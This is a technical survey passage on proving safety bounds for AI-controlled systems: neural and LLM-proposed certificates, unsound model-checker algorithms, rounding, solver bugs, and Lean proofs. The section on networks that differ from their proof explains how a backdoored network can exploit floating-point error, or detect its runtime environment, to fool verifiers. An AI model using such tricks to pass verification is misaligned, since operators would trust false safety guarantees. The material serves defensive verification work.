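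Strong guarantees are harder to prove this way. These papers scale V so that it starts at 1 or less. A guarantee of 99.9999 per cent then requires V to be at least a million in unsafe states. Such a steep function has a huge Lipschitz constant, so the cells must be tiny. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) instead train the network to represent the logarithm of V, which has to rise only from 0 to about 14. In one of their examples, this allows cells more than 60 times as wide in each dimension. They also calculate tighter Lipschitz constants for the networks.

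The table shows the highest guarantee for which at least eight of ten training runs succeeded within 30 minutes each. The highest guarantee attempted was 99.9999 per cent.

| System | State variables | Guarantee | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9999% | 42 seconds |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | 99.9999% | 175 seconds |
| Pendulum | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 seconds |
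| Collision avoidance | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 seconds |
| Triple integrator | 3 | 99.9999% | 454 seconds |
| Planar robot | 3 | 99.99% | 400 seconds |

Without the two improvements, the method proved guarantees of 99.9 per cent on the first system and 80 per cent on the pendulum and on collision avoidance, but none on the harder layout. In preliminary tests with four state variables, the improved method proved guarantees of up to 99.99 per cent within 90 minutes, but in only five of ten runs. The main obstacle is the number of cells, since a grid with 100 divisions per variable has 10,000 cells for two variables and 100 million for four.

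The guarantee covers the policy that the loop outputs, which may differ from the input policy, so the operator has to install the new one. Checking the finished certificate requires repeating the search over all cells, so the program that does this becomes part of the trusted base.

### Properties about what keeps happening

Some requirements go beyond avoiding a set of states and concern endless behaviour, such as "a server that keeps receiving requests keeps answering them". In 2025, two groups published certificates that can give a minimum probability for any property of this kind. In *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025) combine the system with a small automaton that tracks the property. An SMT solver then finds the coefficients of a polynomial certificate, as in Mallik and Žikelić's method for parametric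 MDPs. They tested the method on random walks.

*Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) splits the proof in two. One function bounds the probability that the system ever leaves a chosen region, and another is used to prove that the property is certain to hold if the system stays inside. The paper's example is a counter that starts at 10, goes up by 1 with probability 0.51 and down by 1 with probability 0.49, and stops at 0. For the region from 0 to 49, the first function gives a probability of at most 0.38 that the counter leaves. The second function, 50 minus the counter, falls by 0.02 per step on average, so the counter can't stay between 1 and 49 forever. It therefore reaches 0 with probability at least 0.62. The true probability is 0.670, and extending the region to 99 raises the bound to 0.664.

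If a search for a certificate fails, it helps to know whether one exists. A proof rule is complete if every system with the property has a certificate under that rule. Abate and Ichtchenko (2026), with funding from ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, give the first complete rules whose certificates assign a single number to each state. The rules apply to systems whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, which excludes continuous systems. For a minimum probability, the bound can be as close to the true value as desired. However, completeness doesn't make a certificate easier to find, and the certificate may be too complicated for any search to find.

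A trained agent may already contain a function that can be made into a certificate. Reinforcement learning often estimates a value function, which gives the total reward the agent can expect from each state, counting later rewards for less. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with the right rewards, subtracting this function from a constant gives a certificate. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step once it is at its goal, and each step of delay reduces a reward by 10 per cent. The goal then has value 10, a state one step away has 9, and a state two steps away has 8.1. Subtracting each value from 10 gives 0, 1 and 1.9, so the new function falls as the agent approaches the goal.

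The theorem assumes that the policy satisfies the property with probability 1, so it can't produce a limit such as 1 per cent. It also assumes the exact value function. In the experiments on small grid worlds, the team calculated the values by solving equations and confirmed the results with PRISM. A value function learned from experience contains errors, so it would be only a candidate that a verifier would still have to check.

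### Language models that write formulas

Language models usually propose a formula instead of a network, which makes the result shorter and easier to check. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) collects 100 systems with one to eight state variables. For 68 of them, the language model had to write a controller as well as a barrier function. The paper's program first looks up a similar system it has already solved and gives the solution to the language model. It tests each proposal on 5,000 sampled states, which eliminates most bad proposals with little computation, and then uses SMT solvers to search for a proof. It returns any state that violates a condition to the language model for the next attempt.

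| Language model | Solved with a single prompt | Solved with the full program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 | 90 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 17 | 46 |

Of the 90 successes, 49 came on the first attempt, so earlier solutions helped somewhat and repeated attempts helped more.

Some of the systems are easy. In one, the state shrinks to a hundredth of its size at every step, and almost any bowl-shaped function proves it safe. In another, the controller can act directly on each of the four variables. A success rate of 90 per cent on this collection therefore doesn't predict the rate on an engineer's own system. When a formula contained a function the solver didn't support, the program could replace it with a polynomial approximation. The proof then applies to the approximate system, unless somebody accounts for the approximation error.

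*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) rules out such substitutions. Its program turns each proposed certificate into a list of obligations, which are the exact statements that the proof rule requires. It sends some to SMT solvers and others to Lean, where a second AI agent writes the proof. Neither agent can change an obligation, and a Lean proof counts only if it passes an audit. Cao and colleagues also proved in Lean that the conditions in the proof rules imply safety.

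### A barrier function in two dimensions

One of their systems has two state variables and two controls, u₀ and u₁, each of which must stay between −1 and 1:

ẋ₁ = x₂ + u₀

ẋ₂ = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁

The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never enter the disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed this barrier function and controller on its first attempt:

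B = 1 − x₁² − x₂²

u₀ = −x₁ / (1 + x₁²) and u₁ = −x₂ / (1 + x₂²)

B is positive inside a circle of radius 1, and the controller pushes both variables towards 0. The proof has four obligations:

| Obligation | Why it is true | What proved it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The controls stay between −1 and 1 | x / (1 + x²) always lies between −0.5 and 0.5 | cvc5, an SMT solver |
| B is at least 0 in every initial state | x₁² + x₂² is at most 0.36, so B is at least 0.64 | Z3, an SMT solver |
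| B is below 0 in every unsafe state | the disc is at least 1.8 from the origin, so B is below −2 | Z3 |
| B is rising wherever B = 0 | see below | Lean |

The last obligation concerns the circle itself, where x₁² + x₂² = 1. The rate of change of B there must be positive. It is

2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (0.2x₁² − 1.4)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂²

The cosine made this obligation hard for the solvers. Z3 and Yices don't support it. dReal does, but it needs a finite range for every variable, and the problem allows the whole plane. cvc5 reached its 30-second limit without an answer. The program then passed the obligation to the Lean agent. The agent's first two proofs failed, one because it cited a nonexistent lemma and the other because of a mismatched argument. Using the error messages, it got the third one right.

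The argument is simple enough to follow by hand:

- On the circle, neither x₁² nor x₂² is above 1. The first two terms are therefore at least x₁² and x₂², which add up to 1.
- The product x₁x₂ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the factor in front of it between −1.4 and −1.2. The third term is thus at least −0.7.
- A cosine is never below −1, so the last term is at least 0.

The total is at least 0.3, so B is always rising on the circle and the system can't get out.

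The proof uses only one fact about the cosine, that it is never below −1. Replacing cos x₁ with an unknown c between −1 and 1 would have left ordinary arithmetic that Z3 and Yices accept. Lean was necessary here because of how the program translated the problem for the solvers, and a better translation might have made Lean unnecessary.

The margin of 0.3 also determines how much model error the certificate can tolerate. If wind or a mistake in the equations adds a velocity of less than 0.15 in any direction, B still rises everywhere on the circle. Without the controller, the first two terms disappear and the rate at x₁ = x₂ = 0.71 is about −0.3, so the system would leave the circle.

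### Results of LLM2Cert

Of the benchmark's 105 systems, 80 come from earlier papers, 11 are harder versions of such systems, and 14 are new. The tasks include stability and safety, and 25 systems have five or more state variables. The language model could make up to five proposals per system, within a total of 40 minutes.

| Method | From papers (80) | Harder versions (11) | New (14) | All (105) |
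| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One proposal, no feedback | 54 | 4 | 5 | 63 |
| Feedback, SMT solvers only | 53 | 3 | 1 | 57 |
| Feedback, Lean only | 57 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| Feedback, solvers and Lean | 66 | 7 | 8 | 81 |

The first row counts the full program's successes that needed no feedback, and isn't a separate experiment. The other 18 successes needed feedback. The first row can exceed the next two because the full program had both kinds of verifier available. The full program also solved eight of the ten systems that BarrierBench had left unsolved.

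The 81 verified certificates had 296 obligations. SMT solvers settled 253 of them and Lean the remaining 43. These 43 were not all beyond the solvers, since the program sent 19 straight to Lean by choice. Another 21 went there after a solver had failed, and three had no translation that a solver could read. To measure what each verifier contributes, Cao and colleagues gave the same 81 certificates to each one alone, with up to 15 minutes per obligation:

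| Verifier | Polynomial systems (41) | Average time | Other systems (40) | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SMT solvers only | 41 | 2 seconds | 18 | 8 seconds |
| Lean only | 30 | 9 minutes | 34 | 11 minutes |

The solvers are faster and more successful on polynomials, but when functions such as the cosine are involved, the Lean agent proves almost twice as many cases as the solvers. Raising the solvers' time limit from 30 seconds to 15 minutes added only one certificate. The Lean agent depends heavily on error messages. Of the 26 obligations for which its first proof failed, it eventually proved 21 with organised feedback, 17 with Lean's raw output, and one when told just that the proof was wrong.

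Cao and colleagues compared LLM2Cert with five earlier programs, most of which train neural networks to act as certificates. The comparison covered the 51 systems that at least one of these programs could handle. Together, the earlier programs verified 19 of the systems by their own standards, but only 11 of those certificates passed when the conditions had to hold exactly. Of the other eight, four relied on an approximate result from a solver and four failed when rechecked. LLM2Cert verified 40 of the 51 under the exact conditions, although it missed two that an earlier program had verified by its own standards.

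Earlier work often relaxed the Lyapunov conditions to suit the solver, for example by excluding a small region around the equilibrium. A Lyapunov function that excludes this region can show that a system gets close to the equilibrium, but not that it settles there. That may be enough for an operator, but the certificate should state this limit.

LLM2Cert covers only deterministic systems, so it can't yet produce a certificate for the server with the random backlog. It also designs its own controllers as short formulas. An operator who wants to keep an existing neural network as the controller, or who needs a limit on the probability of harm, still has to use the neural certificates, whose proofs cover systems with two to four state variables.

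## Errors in probabilistic model checkers and their certificate checkers

A certified bound can be wrong if the program that checked the certificate has an error, and an uncertified bound can be wrong if any part of the model checker does. A checker is sound if whatever it declares safe is safe in the model it was given. A tool that returns a number is sound if the true probability lies within the promised error of that number. Chatterjee and colleagues list four causes of wrong results: ordinary bugs, algorithms that are unsound even when programmed correctly, rounding, and errors in outside software that the tool relies on. For years, the most widely used algorithm was of the second kind.

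### Value iteration that stops too early

That algorithm is value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equations. Since the values may approach the answer without ever reaching it, the program needs a stopping rule. Usually it stops when no value has changed by more than a small threshold, such as 10⁻⁶, in the last round. But the values can change this slowly while they are still far from the answer.

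Suppose that, every second, an idle server has a one-in-10-million chance of an outage and an equal chance that its owner retires it for good. One of the two must happen eventually, so the probability of an outage is 0.5. The first round of value iteration raises the estimate of this probability from 0 to 10⁻⁷. This change is below the program's stopping threshold, so the program stops and reports 10⁻⁷.

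Haddad and Monmege (2016), in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, demonstrated the problem in PRISM with a chain of 21 states, which one can picture as a row of squares. A counter starts in the middle and moves one square left or right with equal probability. From every other square it either moves one square further out or jumps back to the middle, again with equal probability, until it reaches one of the ends. By symmetry, it reaches the left end first with probability 0.5, but only one attempt in 512 gets to either end. With a threshold of 0.001, the results were:

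| Method | Rounds | Probability of reaching the left end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value iteration, threshold on the change itself | 10 | 0.00098 |
| Value iteration, threshold on the change relative to the value | 780 | 0.198 |
| Interval iteration | 10,548 | between 0.4995 and 0.5005 |

In both runs of value iteration, PRISM reported that the calculation had converged. Value iteration starts at 0 and works upwards, so stopping early underestimates the probability of harm. If the left end represented an outage and the limit on its probability were 0.01, the first result would pass, although the true probability is fifty times the limit.

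In *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, Baier, Klein and colleagues (2017) found that, with a threshold of 10⁻⁶, 67 of 294 results on PRISM's own benchmarks were off by more than the threshold. Most of the errors were small, with 17 above 10⁻⁴, two above 10⁻³ and none above 10⁻². But in separate work on a model of an error handler, the team found that value iteration gave 0.329 when the right answer was 0.687. Users can't tell from a tool's output whether a result has an error this large or a harmless one.

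A lower threshold helps, but nobody can tell in advance how low it must be. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) gives an example with five states and a true probability of 0.75. Both PRISM and Storm returned 0.7248 with a threshold of 10⁻⁶ and 0.7497 with 10⁻⁸.

### Interval iteration

Interval iteration, one of the two methods Storm uses to produce certificates, keeps a low and a high estimate of the probability for each state. The low estimates start at 0 and the high estimates at 1, except in states whose value is already known. The true probabilities always lie between the two, so the program avoids stopping too early by continuing until the estimates are close enough. Haddad and Monmege prove a limit on the number of rounds, which for the row of squares is about 70,700, nearly seven times the number the program needed.

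The high list can get stuck if a policy can stay in a group of states forever. Suppose the update agent can also choose "wait", which leaves a working server as it is. In the first round "wait" gives the working state an average of 1, so its entry in the high list stays at 1 and never comes down to 0.02. The program must therefore simplify the model first. For a maximum probability, it merges each such group into one state and keeps only the actions that lead out of it, here by deleting "wait". For a minimum probability, it can give the whole group the value 0 because a policy that stays there never causes harm, unless the group is the target.

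On the PRISM benchmarks, interval iteration usually took only modestly longer than value iteration, but it is still slow on models where value iteration converges slowly. The five-state example needed about 300,000 rounds. For the idle server, narrowing the gap between the lower and upper bounds to one in a million would take about 69 million rounds.

Quatmann and Katoen therefore developed a faster method, sound value iteration. After k rounds, let h(s) be the probability that a run from state s has already reached harm, and u(s) the probability that its outcome is still open. In a Markov chain, the true probability from the initial state s₀ then lies between

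h(s₀) + u(s₀) · m and h(s₀) + u(s₀) · M

where m and M are the lowest and highest values of h(s) / (1 − u(s)) over all states whose outcome is open. The idle server has only one such state. After one round h is 10⁻⁷ and 1 − u is 2 × 10⁻⁷, so m and M are both 0.5 and the method has the exact answer at once. The gain is usually much smaller, with an average speed-up of about 20 per cent on the benchmarks.

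### Rounding

These guarantees assume exact arithmetic, but most tools use floating-point numbers, which have about 16 significant digits. Computers store them in binary, which cannot represent 0.1, 0.2 or 0.02 exactly, so 0.1 × 0.2 comes out as 0.020000000000000004. A checker using this arithmetic would reject the exact certificate for the update agent (0.02 for working and 0.20 for degraded) because the computed average after "fast" would exceed 0.02.

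Rounding can make a checker reject a valid certificate, which is harmless, but it can also hide a violation. Hartmanns (2021), in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a small model in which the probability of reaching a certain state is 0.5 + 10⁻¹⁸, and used three tools to check whether it was at most 0.5. Storm wrongly reported that it was, even with its `--sound` option, and so did the Modest toolset's model checker, mcsta, with interval iteration. PRISM was wrong by default, and its result with interval iteration depended on the precision requested. PRISM and Storm both gave the correct result with exact arithmetic.

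An excess of 10⁻¹⁸ would not matter to any operator, but rounding errors can add up over many steps. Hartmanns recalls a Patriot missile battery whose clock used a rounded value of one tenth of a second. After 100 hours of operation, the battery's estimate of an incoming missile's position was off by more than half a kilometre, and 28 people died. In a 2020 competition for probabilistic model checkers, mcsta ran value iteration until rounding prevented any further change. In 9 of the 44 cases it attempted, the result's error still exceeded the competition's limit.

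Hartmanns's remedy is directed rounding. Processors can round every result down or up on request, so the program rounds down when computing the low list and up when computing the high list. It keeps the model's probabilities as exact fractions and rounds them the same way for each list. The true value then always lies between the lists. If rounding stops them from getting closer, the program returns the interval it has, which may be wider than the user asked for.

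If the limit falls inside the interval, the only correct answer is "unknown". All of Hartmanns's versions with directed rounding gave this answer for his model. They couldn't confirm the update agent's limit of 0.02 either, because the worst case is exactly 0.02 and the high list would stay slightly above 0.02. The operator could raise the limit to 0.0201 or use exact arithmetic.

The cost of directed rounding depends on how the program sets the direction. On an Intel laptop, Hartmanns found roughly the following:

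| How the program sets the direction | Extra running time |
| --- | --- |
| Standard C function, called twice per state and round | very large |
| Processor instructions, issued twice per state and round | about double |
| Only twice per round, with a separate pass for each list | almost none, but separate passes can take up to twice as long as a joint pass |
| As part of each arithmetic instruction (AVX-512 processors) | almost none |

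Exact fractions avoid rounding, but they get longer as the computation proceeds. In the update model, each round of value iteration for the cautious policy adds two decimal places, so after 1,000 rounds the numbers have about 2,000. This makes exact arithmetic impractical for value iteration on large models. A certificate checker applies the Bellman operator only once, so it can use exact fractions, as the verified checker from Chatterjee and colleagues does.

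Their certificate generator can then use fast floating-point arithmetic, since an exact checker rejects any list that rounding has made invalid. Ordinary rounding often made lists invalid. Directed rounding and smoothing both reduced the number of invalid lists. Smoothing replaces each entry with a weighted average of its old value and the one the Bellman operator gives. This keeps the entries moving steadily in one direction, so a small rounding error is less likely to invalidate the list. The best version combined both methods and gave the old value a weight of 5 per cent.

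### Mistakes in published algorithms

People can make mistakes when they write down or program a correct idea. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) reports two cases. The published pseudocode for sound value iteration omits a detail that matters for only one of the 78 models in a standard benchmark collection. A test on ten of these models, chosen at random, would have missed the mistake 87 per cent of the time. In the second case, mcsta's interval iteration for expected rewards diverges on some inputs.

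The pseudocode for interval iteration in Haddad and Monmege's preprint also contains a mistake. The last line of the loop overwrites the new lists with the old ones instead of the reverse, so a program that followed it literally would repeat the first round forever. Any programmer would notice this immediately. The omission in sound value iteration is more worrying because its effects appear so rarely.

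### Verifying the algorithm or only the checker

One remedy is to prove the whole algorithm correct, as Kohlen and colleagues did for interval iteration in Isabelle/HOL. They first proved that the method works with real numbers. They then replaced the real numbers with floating-point numbers, always rounded in the safe direction, and replaced the mathematical description of the MDP with the arrays that mcsta uses. At each stage, they proved that the bounds stay correct. The final program is in LLVM code, a low-level language that a compiler turns into machine code.

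The verified version was tested on 49 benchmark cases with between one million and 100 million states, and it finished each within the ten-minute limit. It ran about as fast as two unverified versions, one using ordinary rounding and the other directed rounding, and used about 20 per cent more memory than the one with ordinary rounding. The proof doesn't guarantee that the floating-point lists get close together, but in every test they came within 10⁻⁶ of each other.

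The other remedy is to leave the algorithm unverified and prove only a certificate checker correct.

| | Verified interval iteration | Verified certificate checker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | directed rounding | exact fractions |
| Practical size in tests | up to 100 million states | up to about a million states |
| Limit exactly equal to the true value | may be undecided | provable |
| Bound from another program | has to recalculate it | can check it directly |
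| Loops that a policy can stay in | unverified code removes them first | ranks cover them where they matter |

Verified interval iteration is the better choice for a large finite model, since it needs no certificate and doesn't use any bound proposed by an AI. A certificate checker is more useful when the bound comes from an untrusted generator. It also lets developers change the generator without redoing any proofs.

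Kohlen and colleagues point out that a checker for interval iteration would need both the entire model as input, which may limit its speed, and evidence that the problematic loops are gone. Certificates for upper limits on harm don't need the evidence about loops.

### A correct checker with the wrong model

Both remedies leave part of the input path unverified. For the certificate checker, Chatterjee and colleagues name three such steps:

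- building the MDP from a description in PRISM's language or JANI
- exporting the MDP and the certificate to files
- parsing those files before the check

In verified interval iteration, mcsta uses unverified code to build the MDP and remove the loops. Unverified code also converts each probability from a fraction to a pair of floating-point numbers. It converts the numerator and denominator, which can each have up to 64 bits, to floating point, then divides them once rounding down and once rounding up. Floating-point numbers can't represent every integer above about 9 × 10¹⁵, so converting a larger numerator or denominator could introduce an error that rounding the division doesn't cover.

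An error on the input path can make a correct checker certify the wrong model. For the update agent, the reviewers approve the PRISM text, but the checker reads a list of states, actions and probabilities that another program made from it. Suppose a bug makes that program keep only the first command for each state. The working state then has only the action "fast" and the degraded state only "repair", so the worst-case probability of an outage is 0.0055, compared with 0.02 in the model that the reviewers approved. Storm computes a certificate for the smaller model, and the checker correctly accepts it as proof that the probability in that model is below 0.01.

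This error goes unnoticed because Storm and the checker work with the same wrong model. If only the checker's parser has a bug, Storm's certificate is for a different model and will often fail, which alerts somebody. But a generator that keeps trying until something passes may find a certificate that is valid only for the misread model. For instance, if the parser loses the label "outage", no state counts as harmful and a list of zeros passes as a certificate.

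### How to judge a checker

1. **Arithmetic.** Find out whether the checker uses exact fractions, directed rounding or ordinary floating-point numbers. Then give it cases with known answers. A model checker should return 0.5 for the idle server and must not confirm that 0.5 + 10⁻¹⁸ is at most 0.5. A certificate checker must reject the list with 0.01 for working and 0.20 for degraded.
2. **Input path.** List every program between the text that the reviewers approved and the numbers that the checker reads. Have the checker print the model it parsed, and compare this with the text or with a model that a different tool built. Then change the text so that "continue" always causes an outage, rebuild the model and check the old certificate again. It should now fail. With the bug that drops commands, it would still pass.
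3. **Proof coverage.** Read the final theorem and its assumptions. The theorem for verified interval iteration assumes a well-formed MDP without the problematic loops, so somebody has to establish both separately. A proof about an algorithm on paper doesn't cover the program that implements it.
4. **Compiler.** Find out which language the proof is about and what translates it into machine code. Isabelle exports the certificate checker as Standard ML, so the export, the ML compiler and the arithmetic library all belong to the trusted base. Hartmanns warns that the GCC compiler may calculate an expression once and reuse the result after the program has changed the rounding direction. He inspected the machine code to rule this out.
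5. **Independent second checker.** Run another checker that different people wrote in a different language, with its own parser. For an upper limit that covers every policy, a short Python function is enough:

```
def accept(model, harmful, x, start, limit):
    if start not in model or not harmful or not harmful <= model.keys():
        return False
    for state, actions in model.items():
        if x[state] < 0 or (state in harmful and x[state] < 1):
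            return False
        for outcomes in actions:
            if not outcomes.keys() <= model.keys():
                return False
            if min(outcomes.values()) < 0 or sum(outcomes.values()) != 1:
                return False
            average = sum(p * x[t] for t, p in outcomes.items())
            if state not in harmful and average > x[state]:
                return False
    return x[start] <= limit
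```

Here `model` maps each state to a list of actions, and each action maps its possible next states to their probabilities. `harmful` is the set of harmful states, and `x` is the certificate. The first test rejects a missing or misspelt label, which would otherwise let a certificate of all zeros pass. Every number must be an exact fraction, which in Python means writing `Fraction("0.10")` with the quotation marks. Without them, Python rounds 0.10 before making the fraction, and the probabilities 0.90 and 0.10 no longer sum to exactly 1. The second checker should also get its model directly from the approved text, because two checkers that read the same exported file will both miss a command that the export left out.

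## Errors in solvers, neural-network verifiers and proof assistants

A short Python function can check a certificate that is a list of numbers, but checking one that is a formula or a neural network takes a larger program, such as an SMT solver, a neural-network verifier or a proof assistant. The user normally has to trust the whole solver or network verifier, which can be hundreds of thousands of lines of code. If the program is a proof assistant, the user mostly has to trust its kernel.

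### What "unsat" proves

To prove a condition, a program asks the SMT solver for a counterexample. The solver answers "sat" if one exists, "unsat" if none does, and "unknown" if it gives up. Take the certificate for the update agent in which p, the probability that "fast" degrades the server, can be anything from 0 to 0.5. The average after "repair" is 0.0538 + 0.19p, and it must not exceed 0.20. The query is therefore

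0 ≤ p ≤ 0.5 and 0.0538 + 0.19p > 0.20

The answer "unsat" proves the condition for every p in the range.

A wrong "sat" does little harm, because the solver also returns a value of p that anyone can check by substituting it into the formula. But a wrong "unsat" makes the checker accept a false certificate, and if the solver returns only that word, the user has nothing to check.

Solvers sometimes give wrong answers. In *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020) tested two leading solvers, Z3 and CVC4, on queries whose answers they already knew. They took two satisfiable formulas, one about x and one about y, introduced a new variable z = x + y, and replaced some occurrences of x with z − y. The combined formula looks harder but must still be satisfiable, so an answer of "unsat" reveals a bug. In four months they found 45 confirmed bugs, 29 of which made the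 solver unsound. The developers soon fixed most of them, but similar testing later found many more.

### Proofs that a small program can recheck

A solver can also supply evidence for "unsat". For the query about "repair", the number 0.19 is enough. Multiplying p ≤ 0.5 by 0.19 gives 0.19p ≤ 0.095, so the average is at most 0.1488 and can't exceed 0.20. This is another application of Farkas' lemma, and a checker can confirm the bound using only multiplication and addition.

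Logical steps need another kind of evidence, a log of the facts the solver derives, which a checker can test. Suppose the solver has two rules: the agent continues only if there is a backup, and a backup exists only if there is free disk space. It logs a new fact, that the agent continues only if there is free disk space. To verify this, the checker assumes that the agent continues without free disk space. The first rule then implies that there is a backup, and the second that there is free disk space, which contradicts the assumption and confirms the new fact. Solvers can log millions of such steps, and the checker never has to search for them.

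The solvers cvc5 and veriT can write proofs in a common format called Alethe, and an independent program called Carcara checks these proofs. If a proof contains steps that the solver left unexplained, Carcara labels it "holey" instead of "valid", and a pipeline should not accept it automatically.

None of this protects against a bad query. If the program that writes the query reverses the range, so that p must be at least 0.5 and at most 0, no number qualifies. The solver then correctly returns "unsat" and can prove it, regardless of what "repair" does. A simple test is to delete the final inequality and run the query again. The result should now be "sat", which shows that the assumptions don't contradict each other.

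### Approximate verdicts

Solvers such as dReal can handle sines and exponentials because they allow a small tolerance, δ. An "unsat" answer is exact, but "delta-sat" means only that the query has a solution after every inequality is relaxed by δ, so the counterexample may be real or only a near miss.

The Lyapunov function V = x² from the earlier example changes at the rate −2x². The solver looks for a nonzero x at which this rate is at least 0, and none exists. With a tolerance of 0.001, it looks for a nonzero x at which the rate is at least −0.001. Since x = 0.01 qualifies, it returns "delta-sat" even though the certificate is correct. A smaller tolerance doesn't help, because some x closer to 0 will always qualify. If the engineer leaves out all x between −0.1 and 0.1, the rate is at most −0.02 and the answer becomes "unsat". This is why so many published Lyapunov certificates exclude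 a small region around the resting point.

### A network that differs from its proof

Most neural-network verifiers use exact real arithmetic in their analysis, while the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic. Suppose one unit of a network adds 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216, in that order. The exact sum is 1. In single precision, the format many networks use, adding 1 to 16,777,216 changes nothing, because the next number the format can represent is 16,777,218. The computed sum is therefore 0, although a processor that adds the two large numbers first would get 1.

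An attacker could use this unit as a switch. Suppose a network controls the update agent and always picks "fast" for a working server. For a degraded server, it picks "repair" if the unit outputs 1 and "continue" if it outputs 0. A verifier that uses real-number arithmetic would report an outage probability of 0.0055, but the deployed network's outage probability would be 0.02.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs to ordinary trained networks that broke a guarantee the verifier had given. Zombori and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, hid a backdoor in a network, and the verifier missed it. Tiny changes to the weights disabled the backdoor because large numbers in the network no longer cancelled, but Zombori and colleagues expected other attacks to survive this defence.

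Rounding outwards, the usual remedy in probabilistic model checkers, yields an interval that certainly contains the exact result, 1, but might not contain the 0 that the deployed network computes. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove this for interval analysis and its variants in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They also built networks that detect the order and precision of operations in the environment where they run, and behave differently depending on what they detect. These networks misled every verifier tested. A verifier could avoid the problem by accounting for the deployment environment, but the researchers argue that this takes far more computation.

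For a small finite model, engineers can run the policy in every state it can reach and record the action chosen, as Gross and colleagues' tool does for language-model policies. If they run the deployed program on the deployed hardware, the record includes the effects of rounding. They still have to make sure that the hardware always adds numbers in the same order, which graphics processors don't always do.

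### Tests and proofs for network verifiers

Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. Standard benchmarks are poor at revealing them because nobody knows the right answer to the hardest cases. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark of networks, each trained to violate the property being checked at an input that common attacks fail to find. Any verifier that reports such a network as safe is wrong, and the benchmark exposed bugs in leading verifiers.

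A verifier can also produce a proof. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) adds this ability to the verifier Marabou. Many networks consist of weighted sums and units that output 0 for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Marabou splits the problem into these two cases, one unit at a time, until the remaining linear inequalities contradict each other. The proof is the tree of cases, with a set of Farkas multipliers at the end of each branch to show the contradiction. In tests on networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, Marabou produced proofs in almost all cases with little overhead. Checking such a proof removes the need to trust most of the verifier, but the proof still applies to a network computed in exact arithmetic.

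A proof about a deployed network must include a definition of floating-point arithmetic. *TorchLean* (2026) presents a framework that defines this arithmetic in the proof assistant Lean. The framework uses the same mathematical definition of the network to run it, bound its outputs and check certificates. It also identifies which claims Lean has checked and which depend on outside software. For instance, if the network runs on a graphics processor, the user must trust that the processor follows the definition.

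Lean itself only recently made this easier. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), its built-in floating-point numbers had no mathematical definition until August 2026, so nobody could prove anything about their values. Users can now prove in Lean that 0.1 + 0.2 is not equal to 0.3 in floating-point arithmetic. The match between the definition and real processors rests on a large set of test cases that the developers ran.

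### Kernels, axioms and placeholders

People, search programs and AI agents can build a proof by any method, because the kernel checks every step. A bug in the software that helped build the proof can make the proof fail, but it can't make a correct kernel accept a false theorem.

A Lean file can compile without proving its theorem. The placeholder `sorry` can replace a missing proof, and the file compiles with a warning. An author can also declare any statement as an axiom, which the kernel then accepts without proof. The command `#print axioms` lists everything a theorem assumes, including any use of `sorry`. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, so anything else on the list needs an explanation.

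Writing an environment model's table of probabilities as axioms can introduce a contradiction. If one AI agent adds the axiom that "continue" causes an outage with probability 0.20 and another adds an axiom that the probability is 0.02, the axioms contradict each other, and any bound can be proved from them. Writing the table as a definition avoids this problem, though the probabilities may still be wrong for the actual server.

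Some commands add to the code that must be correct for a proof to be trusted. With `native_decide`, Lean compiles a calculation to machine code, runs it and accepts the result as a proof. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) uses a bug in one of Lean's text functions to get a bogus proof of the theorem accepted this way. The bug was outside the kernel, and the axiom list shows that such a proof relies on the compiler. Ilunga's team found the bug while testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer.

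Even if Lean's kernel has no bugs, its proofs can be trusted only if Lean's logic is consistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) cites earlier results showing that the logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory remains consistent after adding infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", a kind of very large infinite set. Set theorists have studied this assumption for about a century, and it is one of the least worrying parts of a safety proof.

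### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The name of a theorem has no effect on its meaning. Here is a Lean theorem that claims to limit the risk of an outage, in cases per thousand, to 20:

```
theorem outage_risk_at_most_20 (risk : Nat) : 20 - risk ≥ 0 :=
  Nat.zero_le _
```

The theorem holds for any risk, even 1,000 in 1,000. `Nat` means the natural numbers, which have no negatives, so Lean defines 20 − 1,000 as 0. The proof uses no axioms or placeholders, and every correct kernel will accept it. The right statement is `risk ≤ 20`, and proving it requires some assumption about the server.

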